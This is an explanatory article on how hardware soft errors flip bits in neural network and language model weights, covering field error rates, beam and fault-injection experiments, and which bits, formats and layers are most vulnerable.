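# Protecting Neural Network Weights from Soft Errors with Error-Correcting Codes and Periodic Checks

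## Why can a flipped bit in memory spoil a neural network?

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of stored numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. Training sets the weights, and running the finished network, called inference, only reads them. A modest image classifier has millions of weights, and a large language model (LLM), which writes text, has billions or trillions. Each weight is stored in memory as a short row of bits, and the network depends on the hardware to return those bits unchanged.

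A flipped bit doesn't always spoil a neural network. A soft error is a wrong bit caused by a passing disturbance that does no lasting damage, so the memory cell works as before once the correct value is written back. At ground level the main cause is probably cosmic rays, which strike the upper atmosphere and set off showers of secondary particles. About 95 per cent of the particles that reach the surface with enough energy to upset a chip are neutrons. A neutron has no charge and cannot disturb a circuit directly, but when it hits an atomic nucleus inside the chip, the reaction can release charged fragments that flip a memory cell. Traces of radioactive material in chip packaging have a similar effect, which is how soft errors became widely known in the 1970s. Electrical noise is a smaller cause.

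Every memory cell has a critical charge, the smallest disturbance that will change its state. Smaller cells and lower supply voltages reduce it. Designers lower the voltage to save energy, so part of the risk comes from a deliberate design choice. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) point to voltage scaling, reduced-precision arithmetic and thin error protection as common ways to improve efficiency that leave hardware more vulnerable to soft errors.

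### Where the weights sit

During inference, a weight usually exists in several copies. The main copy sits in DRAM, the dense memory outside the processor. GPUs, the graphics chips that run most large networks, use a fast, stacked form of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The hardware loads weights from DRAM into SRAM, a faster but much less dense memory on the processor itself, and then into registers, tiny stores right beside the multipliers. Specialised AI chips move weights in much the same way. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025) describes DRAM feeding a shared on-chip buffer, which feeds small buffers inside each processing element.

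Chips from the company Groq are an exception because they keep the weights in on-chip SRAM throughout (Bitar, Vayalapra and colleagues, 2026, *SHIP*). A group of 72 chips holds 16.56 GB, or about 230 MB per chip, so Groq spreads one model over hundreds or thousands of them. A flip in this SRAM matters as much as a flip in DRAM does on other machines, because the SRAM holds the weights for as long as the model is in service.

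### Why a flipped weight stays flipped

How long an error lasts depends on which copy it hits. A flip in a register spoils the few multiplications that use it. A flip in an on-chip buffer lasts until the processor loads fresh data over it. But a flip in the main copy has nothing to remove it, because inference never writes to the weights. Every later input meets the same wrong number until something rewrites it, whether a reload from disk or a memory controller that repairs the word and writes it back. (The same property helps the defender. Since the right values never change during service, an engineer can compute check data for them once, in advance.)

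Unlike weights, activations are intermediate values that the network computes anew for each input and soon overwrites. An error in an activation, or in the arithmetic that produced it, therefore affects only one inference.

An LLM writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes a full pass through all the layers. The model also keeps a store of the conversation, called the KV cache, and feeds each new token into the next pass. An arithmetic error in one pass can therefore leave a wrong entry in the cache or produce a wrong token, and the rest of that answer may drift. The error does not affect the next user's request unless the system reuses the damaged cache. A flipped weight, however, affects every pass of this answer and of all later answers.

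Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, compared bit flips in stored weights with bit flips in freshly computed activations. They flipped one bit per trial in three open LLMs of 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems that call for long answers, the models averaged 42.43 per cent correct without faults. When a bit flipped while the models were reading the prompt, they averaged 40.18 per cent if it was in an activation and 38.23 per cent if it was in a weight.

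On multiple-choice questions, however, a flip in the arithmetic behind the first token did more harm than a flipped weight. The first token settles the answer, so the flipped weight had no later passes to affect. The trials also stopped after a single answer, whereas a server may read the same damaged weight for thousands of requests, giving it far more chances to cause errors.

A particle strike in memory usually flips the bit in a single cell, but one fault in an arithmetic circuit can spread through many gates before it reaches a result. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the logic gates of a production-class GPU for more than three million simulator hours. Single-bit flips made up a minority of the bit-flip patterns, and other faults turned results into zero, infinity or NaN ("not a number", the code for an undefined result). A single flipped bit is therefore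 a much better model of errors in stored weights than of errors in arithmetic.

### What one flip does to a number

The damage depends on which bit flips and on how the format uses that bit. Many LLMs store their weights in float16, a 16-bit format that works like scientific notation in base two. Bit 15, the leftmost, gives the sign. Bits 14 to 10 hold the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and bits 9 to 0 hold the mantissa, which supplies its finer digits. For ordinary numbers the value is

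(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + mantissa/1024).

The number 0.5 has exponent 14 and mantissa 0. The other widely used format for weights is int8, which stores a whole number from −128 to 127 in eight bits. Its leftmost bit counts as −128, and the rest count as 64, 32, 16 and so on down to 1.

| Stored value | Bit that flips | Bits afterwards | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16: 0.5 (0 01110 0000000000) | 0, last mantissa bit | 0 01110 0000000001 | 0.50049 |
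| | 9, first mantissa bit | 0 01110 1000000000 | 0.75 |
| | 13, second exponent bit | 0 00110 0000000000 | 0.00195 |
| | 14, top exponent bit | 0 11110 0000000000 | 32,768 |
| | 15, sign | 1 01110 0000000000 | −0.5 |
| int8: 3 (00000011) | 0, last bit | 00000010 | 2 |
| | 6 | 01000011 | 67 |
| | 7, sign | 10000011 | −125 |

Flipping the top exponent bit causes the largest change in the table. This bit adds 16 to the exponent, so turning it from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary number by 2^16, or 65,536. The bit is 0 in every float16 value smaller than 2 in size, and trained weights are mostly well below 1, so a single flip can multiply nearly any weight in the network by that factor. (A weight between 1 and 2 becomes infinity or NaN.) Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 shrinks the number instead, as bit 13 does in the table, and the network then loses at most the contribution of one weight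 among many. Li and colleagues injected faults into image classifiers and found that flips from 0 to 1 in the high exponent bits were more likely to change the result than flips from 1 to 0.

When the corrupted weight is multiplied by an input of 0.2, it adds about 6,554 to a sum instead of 0.1, and the thousands of other terms in that sum no longer matter. The next layer multiplies this inflated output by a row of its own weights and adds the products into all of its outputs. Two layers later, the error affects every number. The largest finite float16 value is 65,504, so a further multiplication can overflow to infinity, and infinity minus infinity gives NaN, which turns every sum it enters into NaN.

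A bit flip in an int8 weight cannot produce a huge value. Software that converts a network to int8 picks a scale factor for each layer (or smaller group of weights), and the real weight is the stored integer times that factor. If a layer's weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, the factor is about 0.004, so a stored 3 stands for 0.012. Flipping one bit can turn the 3 into 67, which stands for 0.26, or −125, which stands for −0.49. Both are wrong for that weight, but they lie within the range that the layer's other weights already cover.

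A flipped bit can change a number more in formats with a longer exponent. Float32, the older 32-bit standard, and bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular in AI, both have eight exponent bits, and flipping the top one from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^128. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced one such flip through a running model, where it turned a value of about 0.2 in a register into 6.8 × 10^37. Huang and colleagues rank quantized integers such as int8 as best able to recover from a flip, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16.

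The ranking of the last two formats, float32 and bfloat16, holds per flip but not necessarily per model. Their top exponent bits are equally dangerous, but a random flip is twice as likely to hit that bit in bfloat16, where it is one of 16 bits rather than one of 32. A float32 model, however, takes up twice the memory and so has twice as many flips. If the same share of bits flips in both models, the expected number of top-bit hits is the same.

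### What comes out at the other end

A fault can have three outcomes. It is masked if the output stays correct. It causes a silent data corruption (SDC) if the output is wrong and no error signal appears. It causes a detected uncorrectable error (DUE) if the hardware detects the fault but cannot repair it, which usually stops the program.

Most bit flips are masked, meaning they do not harm the network's output. Most mantissa flips are lost in sums over thousands of terms, normalisation between layers rescales stray values, and the final choice of a word or class depends only on which score is highest. Chai and colleagues flipped one bit per run in the registers of a GPU running six small LLMs, and about 78 per cent of runs were unharmed. That figure does not measure how often errors occur, because every run received a flip. Masking is weaker protection for a weight than for an activation,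 because the corrupted weight stays in memory. In a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through only a few of its sub-networks, a flipped weight in an idle sub-network has no effect until a prompt uses that sub-network.

The main danger is silent data corruption (SDC), which studies define differently. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of LLM training, counts any incorrect result that triggers no failure signal or crash. Chai and colleagues count any output that differs from the fault-free text by even one token. Li and colleagues, who studied image classifiers, mostly counted a corruption when the top-ranked class changed. An SDC rate from one study therefore can't be applied to another without checking that their definitions match.

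Wen and colleagues flipped random weight bits in LLMs and sorted the resulting bad answers into malformed tokens, drifts into another language, faulty reasoning in fluent prose, and answers that broke off early. Faulty reasoning dominated at the lowest error rates, and a reader could easily take it for an ordinary mistake by the model.

Over 90 per cent of the DUEs in the GPU experiment by Chai and colleagues came from causes such as illegal addresses, registers and operands. Weights are used in multiplication and almost never as addresses, so a flipped bit in a weight is unlikely to cause a crash. When a weight error does cause a DUE, the memory's error-correcting hardware has normally detected it. NVIDIA lists single-bit error correction as a feature of its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. For errors that cannot be corrected, NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors* describes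 a procedure in which the GPU marks the affected page of memory as unusable while unaffected programs keep running.

*ReaLM* (2025), a study of errors in LLM arithmetic, assumes that error-correcting codes take care of memory and that only computation needs further study. Huang and colleagues object that not all GPUs or on-chip memories have full protection. The disagreement is partly about which machine is meant. *ReaLM*'s assumption fits a data-centre GPU with protected HBM, while the objection fits a low-voltage accelerator with unprotected SRAM, or a computer in orbit.

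Engineers can compare such machines by their bit error rate (BER), the share of stored bits that are wrong when the hardware reads them, and by the expected number of flips, which is the BER times the model's size in bits. An LLM with 8.5 billion float16 weights occupies about 1.4 × 10^11 bits. At a BER of 10^−12, which Wen and colleagues give as the low end for protected data-centre DRAM, the expected number of flips is 0.14, which means about a 13% chance of at least one. At 10^−9, within their range for on-chip SRAM at normal voltage, the expected number is about 137, of which eight or nine would hit a top exponent bit on average.

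Accuracy loss is a network's test score without faults minus its score on the same test with faults, usually averaged over many random sets of bit flips. The average can mislead, because a loss of one percentage point may come from 49 harmless trials and one that lost 50 points. The measure is also useful only if the network scores well without faults. Huang and colleagues found that faults barely changed the results on tasks where their models scored near chance, since those scores had little room to fall.

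Defences against these errors fall into three families. Error-correcting codes (ECC) store extra bits, computed from the data, that let the hardware locate and repair a limited number of flips. Checks test the weights or a layer's results at chosen moments, for instance by comparing sums over a matrix with sums recorded earlier, and trigger a repair if the test fails. Replication stores or computes everything twice, so that a mismatch reveals an error, or three times, so that a majority vote can correct one bad copy.

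## How often do such errors happen, and how are they reproduced in experiments?

Operators learn about memory errors from the memory's own error-correcting hardware, so nearly all field data come from machines that have it. The usual code, SECDED, adds check bits to each block of data to form a codeword, and it can correct one flipped bit per codeword and detect two. A corrected flip doesn't disrupt the user's program, but two flips in one codeword, a double-bit error, usually end it.

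### What supercomputer logs show

Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, analyzed two and a half years of error logs from Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 NVIDIA A40, A100 and H100 GPUs. The 848 A40s and A100s logged 32 double-bit errors. They also logged 38,905 memory errors that the GPU failed to confine to one program, but a single GPU produced 99 per cent of these. One such fault lasted 17 days because no monitoring prompted a reset. Excluding these unconfined errors, the time between errors was over 30 times longer for memory than for the rest of the GPU hardware.

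Memory errors were rare but usually fatal to the job. Nine of the ten jobs that met a double-bit error failed, as did 514 of the 529 that met an unconfined one. (The researchers blamed the GPU whenever an error fell within the 20 seconds before a job died, so a few of these may be coincidences.)

In a later version under the same title, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) left out the A40s and started the count in October 2022, after the test phase in which most of the double-bit errors had occurred. They compared the two GPU types that data centres use most for AI:

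| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per GPU | 40 GB | 96 GB |
| GPU-hours observed | 9.6 million | 2.1 million |
| Uncorrectable memory errors | 34 | 24 |
| Mean time between them, per GPU | 283,271 hours (32 years) | 88,768 hours (10 years) |
| Mean time between them, per GB | 11.3 million hours | 8.5 million hours |

An H100 has 2.4 times the memory of an A100, which accounts for most of the gap between 32 years and 10. Per gigabyte, the H100's time between errors is still 24 per cent shorter, but chance alone could easily produce that difference, since there were only 34 errors for one GPU model and 24 for the other.

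The A100s and H100s differ much more in the kinds of error they had. NVIDIA's driver treats an error as uncorrectable if two bits flip in one codeword or if single-bit errors recur at one address. On the A100s, 33 of the 34 uncorrectable errors were recurring single-bit errors, which suggest a weak memory cell rather than a passing particle. On the H100s, 17 of the 24 were double-bit errors. The newer memory may be more prone to these, but the H100s had run for only 146 days, and Delta's older GPUs also had most of their double-bit errors when they were new.

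The H100s stayed usable after 92 per cent of their uncorrectable errors, but the programs running on them could still be lost, because the GPU confines an error by killing any program that used the bad address. In one case a double-bit error ended a job that had been running for almost 23 hours, and the machine took no new work for another 19 hours. A server running a neural network would have to restart and reload the weights, but no user would get a wrong answer.

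### Corrected errors and multi-bit errors

Delta's logs leave out isolated single-bit errors, so they cannot show how many flips the hardware corrected. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead uses data from the error counters of 10,693 GPUs in three supercomputers. On Perlmutter, the largest of the three, the counters recorded 7.0 million corrected single-bit errors and 17,926 double-bit errors in 45.8 million GPU-hours. Only 4.5 per cent of the GPUs had any single-bit errors, and 1.4 million of the errors occurred on one day.

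Seven million corrections can come from fewer than seven million flips, because a faulty cell can raise the counter every time a program reads it. Delta once logged about 300 errors a minute for eight hours, which suggests failing hardware rather than cosmic rays. If each burst within an hourly log entry counts once, Perlmutter had 2,016 single-bit events.

Most of Perlmutter's GPUs have 40 GB of memory, or 3.2 × 10^11 bits, so seven million errors is roughly 5 × 10^−13 per bit per hour, and 2,016 events is roughly 1.4 × 10^−16. The soft error rate is probably closer to the lower figure, since particle strikes do not come in day-long bursts.

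Ordinary server memory has a similar raw error rate. According to *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays* (2024), the MareNostum 3 supercomputer in Barcelona logged 4.5 million corrected errors in 2 trillion megabyte-hours, or about 3 × 10^−13 per bit per hour. Mobile-phone memory in a prototype machine in the same city had errors at about 80,000 times that rate. Rates can differ widely even on identical hardware. Zhu and colleagues compared two A100 supercomputers and found that the rate of double-bit errors on Polaris was more than 2,500 times the rate on Delta. A field error rate for DRAM therefore means little without knowing the machine and how errors were counted.

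Multi-bit errors are much rarer than single-bit ones. MareNostum 3 had 71 uncorrected errors, one for every 63,000 that its hardware corrected. Multi-bit errors do not seem to be independent flips that occur in the same codeword by chance, because 29 of the 35 GPUs with double-bit errors on Perlmutter also had single-bit errors, mostly on the same day. The Perlmutter study therefore suggests treating single-bit errors as a warning. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, a study of the 27,648 GPUs in the Summit supercomputer, also found that double-bit errors were rare but always ended the job. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* describes the share of multi-bit errors as growing, which makes the simple codes in current GPUs less adequate.

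### Neutron beams

Logs mix soft errors with worn and badly made cells. To measure the effect of particles alone, researchers put a working chip in a beam of neutrons and count the errors. The count divided by the fluence, the number of neutrons that crossed each square centimetre, gives the chip's cross-section:

σ = errors / fluence.

Multiplying σ by the natural flux, about 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour at sea level, gives errors per hour. Engineers usually state this rate in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours (Hari, Rech and colleagues, 2020, *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model*).

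In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) ran image-recognition networks on GPUs in a neutron beam and compared the results with error-free outputs. The beam delivered 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, with energies distributed like those of atmospheric neutrons. An hour in the beam delivers as many neutrons as about 110,000 years at sea level. Software and hardware watchdogs restarted the program or the computer whenever it hung.

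The error count from a beam test can be scaled to sea level only if two errors rarely occur in the same run. Two strikes in one run are almost impossible in nature, so a beam that often caused them would produce failures that would almost never occur in normal use. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues therefore kept the rate below one error per 1,000 runs. Keeping errors this rare also means that small devices need long exposures. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) tested a small digit-recognising network on a reconfigurable chip by repeating a pass over 6,000 images 21 times, which took 7 hours and 10 minutes of beam time for each configuration.

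*Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* (Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues, 2022) gives a rate of about one error every three to four years for a modern GPU at natural flux. At that rate, a million such GPUs would have roughly 700 to 900 errors a day.

That estimate looks too high for errors that reach the output. A GPU that fails once in 3.5 years is exposed to about 400,000 neutrons per square centimetre between failures, and the beam described above delivers that many in about a tenth of a second. At that rate, keeping errors below one per 1,000 runs would require each run to finish in about a tenth of a millisecond, which is far too short for these networks. The estimate may count raw upsets, including those that the hardware corrects. At the field rates from Delta, a million A100s would have about 85 uncorrectable memory errors a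 day from all causes, and a million H100s would have about 270.

Beam tests have other limits. The GPU tests by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues covered only the processor and its on-chip memory, not the DRAM that holds the main copy of the weights. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* reports beam tests of HBM2, but the beam itself damaged some cells and caused intermittent errors that natural radiation would not. Beam tests also don't show where a particle struck, so researchers have to guess how a wrong output came about.

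### Fault injection in software

Most research on protecting weights uses software fault injection, which needs no special equipment. The researcher loads a trained network, chooses a BER and flips each stored bit with that probability. The program then measures accuracy on a test set, restores the clean weights and repeats with new random flips until the mean accuracy stabilizes.

Estimating mean accuracy precisely can take many trials. If accuracy varies between trials with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard error of the mean is 1 point after 100 trials and 0.1 points after 10,000. Small experiments can also miss rare flips that ruin the network. If one flip in 1,000 does this, 500 single-flip trials have a 61 per cent chance of never hitting such a flip, while 5,000 trials have less than a 1 per cent chance. Chai and colleagues used 500 runs for each bit position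 and 5,000 per model when they compared layers.

Researchers can also inject faults closer to the hardware. Chai and colleagues flip bits in registers, which captures details of the running program that flipping bits in a weight table leaves out. Simulating the chip's internal circuits is more detailed still but very slow. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues cite an estimate of 480,000 hours for one matrix-multiplication set-up.

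Single-bit flips simulate errors in stored weights better than errors in arithmetic. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues compared single-bit flips in instruction results with a mixture that also included random values and faults across whole groups of 32 threads. In 16-bit arithmetic, the mixture produced 3.5 times as many errors that changed what the network detected, and 8.7 times as many in 32-bit arithmetic. Its results were close to those from the beam experiments.

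Fault injection alone cannot give an error rate, because the researcher causes every fault. Hari and colleagues combined it with beam tests. The beam tests measure how often each type of instruction gives a wrong result, and injection measures how often that error reaches the program's output. Multiplying the two, and adjusting for how often the program uses each instruction, gives a rate of silent data corruption. They found that using only one of the two steps overestimated the rate.

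### Simulating the gates

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, the large GPU simulation from the first section, introduced errors at the lowest level by fixing one point in the circuit at 0 or 1 and running 63 small test programs. About 25,000 cases ended in silent corruption and 28,000 in a detected error or a hang.

Of 600 million wrong values, 50.7 per cent had become zero, 1.0 per cent had become infinity or NaN, and the remaining 48.3 per cent were ordinary numbers with flipped bits. A check that looks only for infinity and NaN would therefore miss nearly all of these errors. Single-bit flips made up less than 40 per cent of the ordinary numbers with flipped bits, or under a fifth of all wrong values. Flips were less common in the exponent than in the mantissa.

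The researchers modelled permanent defects in logic, such as those from wear or poor manufacture, and assumed that ECC protected the memories, so their numbers should guide tests of faulty arithmetic. Tests of stored weights can mostly use single-bit flips, with some multi-bit errors included because these also occur in the field.

### Are the usual error rates realistic?

Experiments on weight protection commonly use BERs from 10^−6 to 10^−1. To compare these with the field rates above, the table assumes that nothing repairs the memory for a month (720 hours) and that every counted error leaves a new wrong bit. It uses the model from the first section, which has 8.5 billion float16 weights, or 1.4 × 10^11 bits.

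| Source of the rate | BER after a month | Flipped bits in the model | Time to reach a BER of 10^−6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlmutter, bursts counted once | 1 × 10^−13 | 0.014 | 830,000 years |
| Perlmutter, all corrected errors | 3 × 10^−10 | 47 | 240 years |
| MareNostum 3, all corrected errors | 2 × 10^−10 | 28 | 400 years |

Even the highest of these rates gives a BER thousands of times lower than the lowest used in experiments. At a BER of 10^−6, the same model would have about 136,000 flipped bits, and at 10^−1, more than four-fifths of its weights would contain at least one flipped bit.

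Natural errors still matter in a large fleet. At the lowest rate in the table, a million GPUs without ECC, each holding this model, would together pick up about 14,000 flipped weight bits a month, about 860 of them in the top exponent bit. These flips would nearly always occur one per machine, so the relevant experiment flips one bit per trial, over thousands of trials.

Results at a high BER do not simply scale down to that case. When flips are rare, the expected accuracy loss is about the number of flips times the average loss from one flip. At 10^−3 the model has more than 100 million wrong bits at once, and its accuracy may already have fallen to chance, where further flips no longer lower it. Keeping a network working at 10^−3 is a hard test for a protection method, but the accuracy preserved there does not measure how much the method would preserve in a data centre.

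Some conditions can produce such rates, the most practical being lowered voltage. The number of failing SRAM cells climbs steeply as the supply voltage drops. But the weakest cells tend to fail first, so each chip has its own pattern of bad bits, and uniformly random flips describe an average over many chips better than any one chip. Writing the correct value back to a failing cell does not help while the voltage stays low.

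Some emerging memories, such as resistive and phase-change memory, store a bit as the electrical resistance of a material. That resistance can drift or vary between cells, and the resulting errors are often mostly flips from 0 to 1 or mostly flips from 1 to 0. An experiment that flips bits equally often in both directions can therefore give a misleading estimate of the damage, because flips from 0 to 1 cause most of it in float16 weights.

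Long accumulation is a weaker justification on the ground, as the table shows. It makes more sense in orbit, where radiation is stronger and reloading the weights may be difficult. Even there, the particle rate would have to be 240 times the rate in the middle row for a memory to reach 10^−6 in a year.

A deliberate attacker can also cause many flips. In a RowHammer attack, a program repeatedly activates a row of DRAM until cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge. In HBM2, the share of flipped bits in those rows can exceed 10^−3. But an attacker who can choose which bits to flip doesn't need a high BER. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues point to earlier attacks in which corrupting the exponent of one number made some networks lose 69 per cent of their accuracy. An average over random flips would largely hide this kind of damage.

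## How much accuracy do flipped weight bits cost?

A random bit flip in the weights of a large language model lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points on average. Most flips don't lower accuracy at all, but a few destroy most of the model's capabilities. The damage depends on the bit's position, the number format, the weight's location in the network and the layers after it.

The average comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B in float16 on 13 benchmarks. For each question, they flipped one bit at a random place in the model and scored the answer, and they repeated this ten times. The table shows results averaged over the three models for flips made while the model was reading the prompt. This is the most realistic timing they tested, because a weight error in a real server is usually present before the prompt arrives.

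| Type of test | Score without faults | Points lost, flipped activation | Points lost, flipped weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice (7 tests) | 72.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Other languages, multiple choice (2) | 49.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics, written answers (2) | 42.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Programming, written answers (2) | 39.4 | 1.7 | 3.1 |

Models lost more accuracy when they had to write an answer than when they only had to pick one. A flipped weight bit lowered their scores by 8 per cent on the programming tests and by less than 2 per cent on multiple-choice reasoning. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, found a similar pattern with other kinds of damage, such as adding random noise to the weights or removing whole layers. Writing a short answer was about 1.5 times as fragile as choosing it from a list,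 and writing it twice in a fixed pattern was eight times as fragile.

They attribute much of the difference between tasks to the answer margin, the gap between the model's score for the right answer and its score for the best wrong one. The model still answers correctly if the flipped bits reduce this gap by less than its original size. Their methods spread the damage over many weights, so the results apply better to memory with a high error rate than to memory with a single flipped bit.

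Huang and colleagues also flipped two bits at once in the same weight. Phi averaged 65.5 over the 13 benchmarks without faults, 64.0 with one flip and 61.9 with two. The loss slightly more than doubled, from 1.6 points to 3.6. That is roughly what one would expect if only certain bit positions do harm, because two flips are about twice as likely to hit one.

### Bit position and number format

In float16, nearly all the loss seems to come from one bit. Huang and colleagues compared the bit positions in Phi's activations on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the model scores 84.0 without faults. A flip in bit 14, the top exponent bit, cut the score to 62.8, while flips elsewhere gave scores between 80.5 and 92.9. (Some of those are well above the fault-free score, so the test was noisy.)

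Bit 14 is one of 16 positions, so a loss of 21.2 points there adds 1.3 points to the average loss over all positions. The measured loss on BoolQ for flips at random positions was also 1.3 points.

Chai and colleagues found harm similarly concentrated in certain bits of a GPU's 32-bit registers. Flips in bits 0 to 12 caused silent data corruption in under 1 per cent of runs. At bit 30, the top exponent bit of float32, the rate reached 23 per cent for GPT-2 and 24 per cent for Llama 3.2. Flipping bit 31, the sign bit, did far less harm, because it doesn't change the number's size and later layers often absorb the error.

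Low-order flips still crashed the program in about 17 per cent of runs, but flipped weights rarely cause crashes, and flips in their low bits look harmless. *LM-Fix* (2025), a detector for flipped weight bits, missed a very small fraction of single flips, mostly in the lowest bits. The missed flips caused no meaningful change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text.

A format with a narrower range removes the dangerous bit but can lower accuracy when there are no faults. Huang and colleagues ran one layer in each of Phi's blocks in int8 and the rest in float16, then injected errors into the arithmetic that produces the first token. On BoolQ, the accuracy lost to a fault fell from 4.7 points to 1.2, but the fault-free score also fell by 1.1 points. Real models run without faults nearly all the time, so this trade is worthwhile only where errors are common.

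### What image classifiers showed first

The link between number format and damage was already clear in 2017. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) simulated faults in the chips that run image classifiers. They tested four networks of 5 to 12 layers and six number formats, flipping one bit per run. They ran 3,000 trials for each latch (a circuit that holds a value between two steps of arithmetic) and 3,000 for each type of on-chip buffer in Eyeriss, a published accelerator design.

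Two of the formats were 32-bit fixed-point formats, in which each bit always stands for the same amount, but their corruption rates differed by a factor of 240. One used 21 bits for the whole part of a number and reached about two million, while the other used 5 and stopped at 32. In the AlexNet network, 7.19 per cent of flips changed the top-ranked class with the wide format, compared with about 0.03 per cent with the narrow one. Without flips, AlexNet's values never went beyond about 700, so most of the wide format's range only allowed flips to cause larger errors.

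In the three larger networks, flips in the buffers that hold weights changed the top class in 3 to 4 per cent of runs, compared with 0.03 to 0.16 per cent for flips in the buffer that passes activations between layers. This is probably because a convolution applies the same small set of weights across the whole image, so one bad weight enters many products. In ConvNet, which has only five layers, ten classes and no normalisation, 66 per cent of flips in the weight buffers changed the top class.

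Li and colleagues left main memory out, where an error would last longer.

In their 2025 retrospective, Li and colleagues recall that researchers had believed neural networks to be largely resilient, since they tolerate small disturbances. The 2017 experiments undermined that belief by showing that one fault could make a classifier take a truck for a bird. But the retrospective also collects estimates for image networks, from the 2017 study and from later ones, and these put the chance that a fault reaches the output at only 0.09 to 1.6 per cent. (It gives the gap between the two fixed-point formats as 260 rather than 240 and calls them floating-point, which looks like a slip.)

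Even a low chance of failure per fault can be too high for a car. The strictest level of the road-safety standard ISO 26262 requires the whole chip to have fewer than 10 failures per billion hours from soft errors, but the 2017 estimate for ConvNet's weight buffers alone was 63.

### How later layers hide an error

Many errors disappear before they reach the output. Image classifiers often use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area of the picture. These operations remove errors that make a value negative or leave it smaller than its neighbours, but large positive errors pass through both. Li and colleagues found that the two operations masked 84 per cent of faults on average.

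Normalisation works differently, by rescaling values against one another. In a common form, it divides each of the n numbers that represent a token by their root mean square:

normalised xᵢ = xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n).

Phi uses 3,072 numbers per token. If they are all about 1 in size and an error raises one of them to 10, the divisor used in normalisation grows by less than 2 per cent, and the other numbers barely change. If the error instead produces 6,554, the value in the first section's example, the divisor becomes 118. Normalisation then caps the bad value at about 55, but it also shrinks every correct value to less than a hundredth of its size. Normalisation therefore limits how far a large error can grow, but a flip in the top exponent bit can still make the correct values negligible by comparison.

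The 2017 experiments show the benefit of normalisation. AlexNet and CaffeNet normalise after each of their first two layers, and errors in those layers rarely changed the network's answer. The other two networks do not normalise, and their convolutional layers were all about equally vulnerable.

### Layers that spread an error

A large language model is a stack of similar blocks. Each block contains an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The MLP lengthens the token's list of numbers (from 3,072 to 24,576 in Gemma), and then a layer called the down-projection shortens it again.

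Huang and colleagues flipped activations in each part of the last block and found the down-projection the most fragile. On BoolQ, errors there cut the three models' scores by 7 to 10 points, and the widening layer was the most robust. They argue that widening dilutes an error over many numbers and narrowing concentrates it, and they use this result to decide which layers need checksums.

The down-projection's position could explain the result equally well. Its output goes straight into a running total that every later block uses. An error in the widened list first passes through a nonlinear function and the down-projection, either of which can shrink it. In these models the down-projection both narrows the list and adds to the running total, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

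A flipped weight in the down-projection corrupts one of the 3,072 numbers the layer outputs for each token, and the next block spreads the error to all of its outputs.

No later layer can mask errors in the output head, the final layer, which scores every possible next token. Chai and colleagues measured how often an error that had reached a given component went on to spoil the output. The rate was over 18 per cent for the output head of Qwen3-0.6B, about 3 to 6 per cent for attention and the MLP, and generally below 2 per cent for normalisation.

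Wen and colleagues got a different order when they flipped random weight bits, with errors in attention and the MLP doing harm at lower bit error rates than errors in the output head. The two results are compatible because Chai and colleagues compared the harm per error, while Wen and colleagues flipped the same share of bits in every component. The MLP typically holds over 60 per cent of the weights, so it received more flips.

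The most robust component in the tests by Wen and colleagues was the embedding table, which supplies the starting numbers for each token. Each row belongs to one token, so a flipped weight there has no effect until that token appears. Mixture-of-experts models benefit in the same way because they use only some of their sub-networks for each token, leaving the other weights idle. Huang and colleagues found that a weight flip lowered the score of a mixture-of-experts version of Phi on ARC, a set of science questions, by 0.7 points, against 1.4 points for the ordinary version. One error in the router, which picks the sub-networks, can do severe damage, but the router holds under 0.1 per cent of the weights.

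Researchers disagree about whether early or late layers are more fragile. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy fell most when errors struck the last three or four blocks, where few layers remain to correct them, though for Phi on ARC the difference was only one or two points. Chai and colleagues found no common pattern. The first layer of Llama 3.2-3B had an error rate near 30 per cent, while most layers of the Qwen models stayed below 5 per cent.

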